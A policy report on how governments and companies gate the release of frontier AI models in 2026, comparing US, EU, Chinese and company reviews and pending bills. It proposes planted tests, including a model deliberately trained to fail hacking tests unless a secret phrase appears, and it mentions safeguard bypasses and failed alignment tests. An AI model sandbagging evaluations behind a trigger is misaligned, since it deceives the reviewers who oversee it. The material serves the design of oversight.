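The restrictions seem to have become lighter. In June officials took one model off the market and limited another to selected customers. No comparable intervention is known for the autumn releases. This pattern fits drift toward approval, but it could also have arisen without drift. Developers may now submit models for review earlier, so that the review ends before the planned launch and causes no visible delay. They may also have built stronger safeguards in response to the June interventions.

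A list of releases can't settle the question, because it would leave out any model that officials quietly stopped. Counting releases therefore gives an approval rate of 100 percent however strict the gate is. GPT-6.1 Astra appears in the table only because OpenAI announced that it was holding the model back.

There are also too few cases to show how often models would be refused. Suppose the government reviewed all five autumn releases and nobody withdrew a model, so the record was five approvals out of five. If the true refusal rate for such models were 40 percent, five approvals in a row would still happen about 8 percent of the time. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, five approvals are consistent with a refusal rate as high as 45 percent.

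On December 1, 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*. The institute had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with no deliberately planted way in, and told the models to find one. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both succeeded with their cybersecurity safeguards switched off. The institute also tested a version of GPT-5.6, but credits only the two newer models with solving its hardest test.

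OpenAI's models thus became better at hacking between July and November, while the known limits on their release did not become stricter. If their safeguards improved as much, the risk to the public may have stayed the same and the effective threshold need not have moved. If the safeguards did not keep up, officials accepted more risk in November than in July. Someone with the classified benchmark scores and tests of each model's safeguards could find out which is true, but the public can't, because the government has published neither the scores nor the level at which it would object.

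### Who does the testing

Kessler told the House committee that the decision on Fable 5 rested on the government's own risk evaluation. When a member asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, Kessler said that this was CAISI's job.

CAISI was poorly prepared to do it. Ball writes that a new director with experience at both OpenAI and Anthropic lost the job within days of starting, and that the staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the spring crisis over Mythos and could not even talk to other agencies. This account is mostly secondhand, and CAISI was working again by late June, when it tested Fable's safeguards and then GPT-5.6. But if the order was still in force in early June, it is unclear who evaluated the risks before the letter went out.

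The office is also small. In the 2024 federal budget, Congress set aside up to $10 million for the AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI the following year. By comparison, BIS asked for $301 million for enforcement alone in 2026, up from $122 million. The NSA has far more money and staff than CAISI, but the order assigns it to decide which models are covered, and it has many other duties.

Developers have filled some of the gap. OpenAI kept its experts in Washington during the review of GPT-5.6, and Anthropic has promised government testers computing power and staff to work alongside them. This help probably improves the tests, because the people who built a model know best how to get the most out of it. But it also makes the reviewer depend on the applicant. An examiner who needs a company's engineers to run the test will find it harder to notice what they leave out, and a company could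 slow an unwelcome line of questions by sending fewer people.

Anthropic is also drafting a shared scale for the severity of bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. It would rate each bypass by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it, and how hard it is to find. The technique that brought down Fable 5 would probably have scored low. Officials needed a scale like this in June. But the first criterion measures marginal risk, so the same bypass would score lower each year as rival models improved. If the government adopts the scale, the companies under review will have written much of the standard used to judge them.

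### Europe, China and the companies' own gates

Europe and China have chosen opposite defaults. OpenAI's internal process is the clearest example of a third kind of gate, in which a company can block its own models.

| Gate | When it acts | Main subject of review | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| US framework | Before release, if the developer takes part | Hacking ability | The release goes ahead |
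| EU AI Act | Mostly after release | Large-scale risks to health, safety and society | The model stays on the market |
| Chinese registration | Before a public service launches | Mostly the content of answers | The service may not launch |
| OpenAI's own review | Before release | Biological, chemical and cyber risks, AI self-improvement, alignment | The model stays inside the company |

#### The European Union

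Constantin points out that Europe has no check before release. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the law's test for "systemic risk," which the law presumes a model meets if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer must also test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

Since August 2, 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because the Commission does not have to approve hundreds of harmless models, it is less likely than reviewers elsewhere to become careless through routine. But it has to restrict or withdraw a product that Europeans already use, which will bring more complaints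 than holding back one they have never tried.

#### China

Since August 2023, China has required public generative AI services that could influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities before launch. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year. It publishes the services it registers but not how many applications failed or how many companies gave up, so the approval rate can't be calculated from these counts.

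China, unlike the United States, publishes a pass mark. A 2024 technical standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. In a sample of 1,000, at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable, and the service must decline at least 95 percent of the questions it should not answer. Much of the test concerns political content, such as threats to state power, and companies may do the assessment themselves. The Chinese gate shows that officials can turn a vague duty into a number and process hundreds of applications. It is weak evidence about gates for dangerous capabilities, because a model could easily pass this test and still be very good at hacking.

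#### OpenAI's review of its own models

GPT-6.1 Astra is the only model in the log that failed a review, and the review was OpenAI's own. In September the company decided not to release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar," according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said it fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The government's benchmark measures only what a model can do to computer systems, so GPT-6.1 Astra could have passed a federal review without anyone noticing this problem.

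OpenAI's refusal is evidence that a company can refuse a model at its own gate. By the earlier reasoning, such a gate should be the laxest of all, because the reviewer's employer loses the revenue from a refusal. But OpenAI may have feared another scandal after the summer's attack, and the loss was smaller than usual because customers could already buy GPT-6 Astra. A better test would be a model that OpenAI needed to catch up with a rival.

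The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity risks, and self-improvement risks. It also covers OpenAI's internal use of the model, which a gate at release would not cover.

OpenAI also let outsiders test the model before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that SecureBio, a biosecurity group, received access on October 26, reported its first findings four days later, got updated versions on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the release. With one layer of safeguards switched off, an early version rarely refused requests to help evade biosecurity screening, although earlier models had refused such requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused all of them.

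Versions with the full safeguards had refused these requests, so the public might never have seen the weakness. But the fix restored a second layer of protection in case the first failed. SecureBio had 18 days with the model before its final report and could not block the release. Its testing still led to a specific improvement that it could check and describe in public. OpenAI's talks with the government over GPT-5.6 produced "many changes," but nobody outside the talks knows whether any made the model safer.

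## How to build an AI deployment gate that can still refuse

The 2026 reviews of frontier models followed no published standard and left no public record of refusals. A law creating an official gate could fix both problems. Its drafters could also learn from older gates, since each way those gates became lenient suggests a feature that might prevent it. Nobody has tried most of these features on AI models, so the evidence for them comes from other fields and from arithmetic.

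### Setting a standard that doesn't move

A gate can have a stricter default for more capable models. Below a stated capability level, a developer would notify the regulator and release the model unless officials objected. Above that level, the developer would have to meet one of the listed grounds for approval before releasing the model.

In the earlier example of 100 models, 5 were dangerous and tests were inconclusive for 40. Suppose 20 of the 100 exceed the capability level, including 4 of the 5 dangerous ones, and tests are inconclusive for 40% of the models above that level and 40% of those below it.

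| Undecided models that must wait | Dangerous releases stopped | Safe models delayed |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 2 | 38 |
| Only those above the level | 1.6 | 6.4 |

The two-level rule stops 80 percent as many dangerous releases and causes about a sixth as many delays. The rule works only if the capability measure identifies the dangerous models, and it would give developers a reason to keep their scores just under the level. Missile export controls already divide items in a similar way. But US chip controls show that a presumption of denial can weaken if nobody defines what overcomes it.

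Publishing the criteria before anyone applies takes little effort, and it means good applicants don't have to guess at them, as Britain's crypto firms did. Officials can also cite a published pass mark when a company complains, though the test questions themselves should stay secret. The evidence that publishing criteria keeps a gate strict is weak, since the EU published its criteria for hazardous chemicals and still approved almost every application.

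The pass mark should be a fixed cap on risk. For example, a rule might require that no more than 2 percent of skilled attackers get past a model's safeguards within 40 hours. If reviewers instead compare each model with the developer's last one or with a rival's, the risk they accept can rise with each approval, without limit. Reviewers did accept risk this way with the space shuttle's O-rings and DePuy's artificial hip, though both cases are famous because they ended badly and may not be typical.

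A fixed cap has two drawbacks. It can hold back a model that adds nothing to what a rival already offers, and it only works for measurable risks. Nobody can yet estimate a model's yearly chance of causing a disaster, so the cap has to apply to something narrower, which may be the wrong thing to limit. The regulator should be able to change the cap, but only through a public rule that covers every developer.

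### Making approval as much work as refusal

A reviewer who must give reasons only for refusals saves work by approving. In the earlier formula, with h = 10, b = 5 and c = 2, the reviewer refused a project only if its chance of being harmful was above 47 percent. If approvals required the same paperwork, the threshold would fall to 33 percent. That would still be far above 5 percent, because written reasons don't change how rarely people trace harm back to a reviewer.

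Endangered-species officials already write an opinion at the end of every formal consultation, yet adverse findings still almost disappeared. Written reasons may be more useful for detecting drift than for preventing it. An auditor could compare the evidence that satisfied officials this year with what satisfied them three years ago. Writing reasons takes reviewers' time, though, and busy reviewers may reuse the same paragraphs.

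The review clock should stop while the regulator is waiting for evidence from the developer. The Institute for Security and Technology criticizes one proposed framework because it would let developers release a model if CAISI, the federal testing office, did not finish in time. Such a gate would depend on CAISI having the capacity to meet its deadlines. Patent research provides good evidence that short reviews let weak applications through, and the evidence on drug deadlines suggests the same.

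But if the clock can stop indefinitely, the result may be a backlog like the one in export licensing. The law could allow two 30-day extensions, each with a published reason. If the evidence were still missing after that, the regulator would refuse the application and the developer could reapply, as the NRC allowed Oklo to do.

The regulator should also publish withdrawals and conditions. Totals can mislead badly without them, as the crypto figures show, but there is little evidence that publishing them makes reviewers stricter. With only a dozen applications a year, even a total could reveal a company's plans, so the regulator might publish each case six months after closing it.

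Outsiders need a way to appeal an approval, because otherwise reviewers face challenges only from applicants they refuse. Sweden's lawsuit over lead pigments shows that an outsider can overturn a lenient decision, but the company had already held its authorization for more than two years. A frontier model could be obsolete in half that time, so appeals would have to move faster. An AI law could let a short list of outsiders, such as state attorneys general, hospitals and the laboratories that tested the model, appeal to a technical panel within two weeks. The panel would need a short deadline too, because rivals might encourage appeals to slow each other down.

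### Permissions that widen, permissions that end

Officials can approve a model's release in stages, first to vetted organizations, then to the public through the developer's own computers, and finally, if at all, as a free download. Each stage would need a new decision, and officials could use what happened in the previous stage to make it.

Early stages rule out common problems better than rare ones. Suppose 300 organizations use a model for two months without a serious incident. By the 3/n rule, up to 1 percent of similar users could still have one in that time, or 10,000 out of a million users. Vetted organizations are also the least likely to misuse a model.

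Permissions could also expire after a year, so developers would have to reapply under the current standard. The evidence for this is mixed. Methyl bromide exemptions shrank under regular review, but European governments kept renewing emergency permits for banned pesticides. Expiry is disruptive once many businesses depend on a model, and it is useless for a model people have already downloaded.

### Who pays the reviewer

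A reviewer's income should not depend on approving applications or on keeping applicants happy. A yearly levy on all large developers, owed whatever the regulator decides, could pay for reviews.

The best evidence on this comes from India. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied 473 factories in Gujarat, which normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. A randomly chosen group of factories instead got randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that a second team would repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and their factories polluted less.

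The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the source of the money mattered. Measuring smoke is also simpler than judging an AI model. But the experiment was a randomized trial in real workplaces, which is stronger evidence than exists for any of the other features.

### Planted tests for AI

An AI regulator would need planted tests like GAO's even more than most licensing offices do, because it would review so few models. Suppose it reviews 12 a year and 5 percent are dangerous. It would receive no dangerous models in 54 percent of years, and it would take about 50 years to receive 30. Reviewers would get almost no practice at refusing, and outsiders could not tell whether the reviewers could still refuse.

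GAO used fictitious companies in its tests, but only a handful of companies can train a frontier model, so an application from an unknown one would give the test away. A real developer would have to submit a deliberately flawed application, working with an outside auditor such as GAO. The auditor would describe the flaw in a sealed record beforehand. Reviewers would know that such tests happen but not when. The auditor would reveal the test as soon as the reviewers decided, so that a mistaken approval could not lead to the model's release.

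The cheaper kind of test puts the flaw in a safety case, the structured argument a developer submits to show that its model is safe enough. For example, the safety case might use results from hacking tests run on an earlier, weaker version of the model, or count ten attacks repeated 50 times each as 500 different attacks.

The more expensive kind puts the flaw in the model. For example, engineers could train a model to fail hacking tests unless the prompt contains a secret phrase. Reviewers would miss this if they relied on the developer's scores, but they might discover the model's real ability by giving it some extra training on hacking tasks.

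#### What a perfect score shows

If reviewers miss a share m of serious flaws, the chance that they catch all n planted ones is (1 − m)<sup>n</sup>. The highest miss rate still plausible at 95 percent confidence makes this chance 5 percent, so m = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>. The table also includes two results with one miss, which need a slightly longer formula.

| Planted flaws caught | Miss rate could be as high as |
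|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 45% |
| 9 of 10 | 39% |
| 10 of 10 | 26% |
| 29 of 30 | 15% |
| 30 of 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 of 59 | 5% |

Reviewers with a perfect score on ten tests could therefore still miss a quarter of serious flaws. These figures hold only if the tests are independent and resemble real applications. If thirty test files all had the same flaw, catching it every time would show only that reviewers can spot that flaw.

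Ten tests a year could detect a collapse in standards but probably not a slow decline. Suppose reviewers catch all ten flaws in the first year and seven of ten in the third. Even if they were equally careful in both years, there would be about an 11 percent chance that all three misses fell in the third year. With four misses, the chance would be about 4 percent, low enough to be a reason to worry.

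Ten full reviews of fake applications would nearly double the work of an office that handles 12 real ones. Most of the tests could therefore be single chapters of a safety case, with perhaps one complete application a year. The auditor should also include some unusual but sound applications, because otherwise an office could pass every test by refusing everything.

Planting a flawed application tests whether reviewers notice the problem, but it is less useful for testing whether they will refuse a company with billions of dollars at stake and allies in the White House. The test would be more realistic if the developer's staff argued for the flawed application as hard as they would for a real one, preferably without knowing it was a test.

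### The proposals before Congress

By early December 2026, several bills and drafts proposed letting the federal government block an AI model, but Congress had not passed any of them. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July. Three senators have been negotiating another bill, and Anthropic has circulated its own draft. Third Way, a center-left think tank, proposed mandatory vetting in August. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes two stricter proposals from the first week of December, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act.

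| Proposal | Who tests | Who can block a model | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Private verifier that the developer hires | Commerce Secretary | The release goes ahead, or resumes after a temporary order |
| Senate negotiators' draft | In dispute | The government, with a challenge in court | Not settled |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluator that the developer may pay | A federal judge | The release goes ahead |
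| Third Way's proposal | CAISI or private verifiers | CAISI or private verifiers | Not specified |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government staff inside the company | Commerce Secretary | Probably waits, since the model must meet federal standards |
| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Waits until the regulator approves it |

#### The FRONTIER Act

Under the July text, no developer needs approval to release a model. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that the Commerce Department licenses. The IVO assesses the developer's safety practices at least every six months. It must send each report to the department and the developer at the same time, which makes it harder for the developer to negotiate changes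 before officials see it.

If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who may suspend the model. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident such as a cyberattack. The risk counts as imminent if it is "present or impending", even if the disaster itself is not.

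The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, before the evidence is conclusive, but the order lapses after 45 days at most. To keep the model suspended, the Secretary must make a written finding by then and, if the developer asks for a hearing, show that adequate evidence supports the order. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding. If the evidence is still inconclusive on day 45, the developer can release the model again, and the Secretary can't repeat the provisional order without materially different facts.

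The bill also has no fixed cap on risk. IVOs judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a model with ten times the benefits of an earlier one could carry nearly ten times the risk and still pass. The department may raise the computing and spending thresholds that determine which developers the rules cover, but may not lower them. As training becomes more efficient, some dangerous models could fall below the thresholds.

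The FRONTIER Act handles comparisons with rivals better. It disregards risks from information that people can already find in sources other than AI foundation models, so a developer could not use this exception by pointing out that a competitor's model gives the same answers.

Officials must give written reasons when they issue or lift a final order, and must publish them with any necessary redactions. Developers publish their own risk assessments when they release a model, but no official has to explain why the release was allowed. The bill also gives outsiders no way to appeal a decision not to issue an order. Members of the public can report safety incidents, but the department is required to review only developers' reports.

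The bill makes emergency orders the only way for federal officials, including the President, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Had it been law during the Fable 5 episode, the Commerce Department could not have used an unexplained export letter for that purpose. This protects developers from arbitrary decisions, but refusing a model would take much more work than it did in June.

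Trahan has since released a revised version without Obernolte's formal support. According to Hashim and colleagues, it still sets no binding federal safety standards but, unlike the July text, would not override stronger state laws.

#### The Senate draft and Anthropic's draft

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a bill that Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating. Companies would have a duty of care to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not agreed on how much power the government should have or who should run the tests.

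Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the Commerce Secretary might be able to require a developer to prove it was taking reasonable precautions. This would work like a presumption of denial if a developer without proof had to keep its model off the market, but not if it only had to pay a fine and could release the model anyway. Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) reported that the talks had stalled by the end of September.

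Anthropic's draft bill sets about the same harm threshold as the FRONTIER Act but makes refusal harder. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), an evaluator that found an imminent threat would inform the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other official could do so. The evaluators would come from a government registry, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

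Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. This is probably right, since officials needed only a letter to stop Fable 5. However, a judge is less exposed to pressure from the White House or a company's lobbyists than a Commerce Secretary. The draft also fits *Freedman* better than the other proposals do, because the government has to go to court and prove its case. It is a reasonable response to clear emergencies, but it would do nothing about a model whose test results were worrying but did not show a clear emergency.

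#### Proposals that hold a model back

Under Third Way's proposal in *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), CAISI or a licensed IVO would have to answer "Is this model safe to release?" before each release, and a model that failed could not go to the public. Sexton objects that the July FRONTIER Act never requires anyone to make this judgment.

Sexton's proposal includes several features that help a gate refuse. Access would widen in stages, starting with organizations that defend critical infrastructure, and evaluations would be as transparent as practicable. Decisions to block or release a model would also be "time-bound." But the proposal does not specify what happens if reviewers are still unsure at the deadline, so it could become either a strict gate or a 30-day delay.

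The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3, has the clearest default. It would require approval before any release of an advanced model, so if the regulator didn't decide, the model could not be released. That protects the public when the regulator is short of staff, but officials can still approve nearly every applicant, as REACH and export licensing show. Much would depend on the regulator's standard and on the private verifiers who did the testing.

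The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. The gate would therefore also cover dangers that arise during development. Models would have to meet federal safety standards. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models improved and require human oversight of AI research.

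Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three bills, and it comes closest to a gate with a fixed standard and independent testers. Its evaluators might still grow sympathetic to the people they work with every day, so it would be sensible to rotate them between companies. Most of the bill's rules would take 18 months to come into force, although the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. Developers released five major models between August and early December 2026, and at that pace they would release about 20 more before the main rules applied.

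### Regulating developers instead of models

Some supporters of AI regulation would rather oversee the company than approve each model. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the FRONTIER Act because it would have verifiers assess whether a developer's safety framework was adequate, instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. California, New York and Illinois have also built their AI laws around safety frameworks, transparency and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

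Company-wide oversight suits a product that changes constantly. If a developer updates its models 50 times a year, reviewers at a gate have to assess all 50 changes or decide which ones don't matter, and 50 similar reviews could easily become routine. Bank supervisors face a comparable problem, and they examine how a bank manages risk without approving each loan. Company-wide oversight also covers theft and internal use, which a gate at release would miss.

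But a company with good procedures can still produce a dangerous model, just as a state with a satisfactory performance review licensed one of GAO's fake companies. Even if a developer has a good framework, someone must still decide what to do with a model when the evidence about it is unclear. If the only penalty were to suspend the whole company, officials would hesitate even more than they do over one product.

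The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte argues that tying the rules to AI spending spares smaller companies unnecessary paperwork. It also means a small developer with a cheap but dangerous model would not need a verifier. The Secretary could suspend such a model under the July text only if its training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

The two approaches work well together. Regulators could oversee a developer's practices all year and leave ordinary updates alone, while requiring approval for any model that crossed a stated capability level. Officials would then make only a few important decisions a year and would have more time for each one. No country has tried both approaches on comparable AI developers, so nobody knows how much the additional gate would improve safety.

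### Verifiers who depend on developers

Several of these proposals rely on private verifiers, which can pay specialists more than a government office can and are less exposed to political pressure. Fathom, which supports the FRONTIER Act, argues that competing verifiers would keep improving their methods, and that the government could revoke a verifier's license if its work failed in practice. But Sexton warns that verifiers could become "rubber stamps" because the companies they audit pay them.

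An example shows when each of them would be right. Suppose a verifier has five clients, each worth $20 million a year. A harsh report carries a 20 percent chance of losing that client, for an expected loss of $4 million. A lenient report carries a 1 percent chance that someone will discover the mistake and the verifier will lose its license, and with it all $100 million. That is an expected loss of only $1 million, so the verifier does better financially by being lenient. If the regulator checked the work often enough to raise the chance of discovery to 5 percent, the expected loss from leniency would rise to $5 million, and the verifier would do better by reporting honestly.

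The July text of the FRONTIER Act requires the department to revoke a verifier's license if models it passed turn out not to meet the standard, even if no disaster has happened. A verifier can keep its license by showing that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, which gives verifiers a reason to report problems. The department can also order another assessment to "reproduce or validate" a finding. But the bill doesn't require routine rechecks or planted tests, so the chance of catching a wrongly passed model could stay low.

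The bill also protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, unless a victim can prove willful misconduct. Without some protection, most companies might turn down the job, since a single disaster could bankrupt them. But the protection also removes one of the main reasons for verifiers not to be too lenient, so the bill has to rely more on the threat of losing a license.

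Developers would also choose their own verifier, as device makers choose ethics boards, and would need to find only one that was lenient. Stricter verifiers would lose business to it and be under pressure to relax their standards. A regulator could prevent this by assigning verifiers at random and paying them from a levy, as in the Gujarat experiment.

A market for private verifiers may not be necessary. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that there are only about five frontier developers, so government testing could be faster and more independent. The obstacle is money. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and calls for at least $100 million a year, whether CAISI reviews models itself or oversees private verifiers.

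Developers may choose their auditors before Congress settles these questions. A White House body called the SI Force has given developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues.
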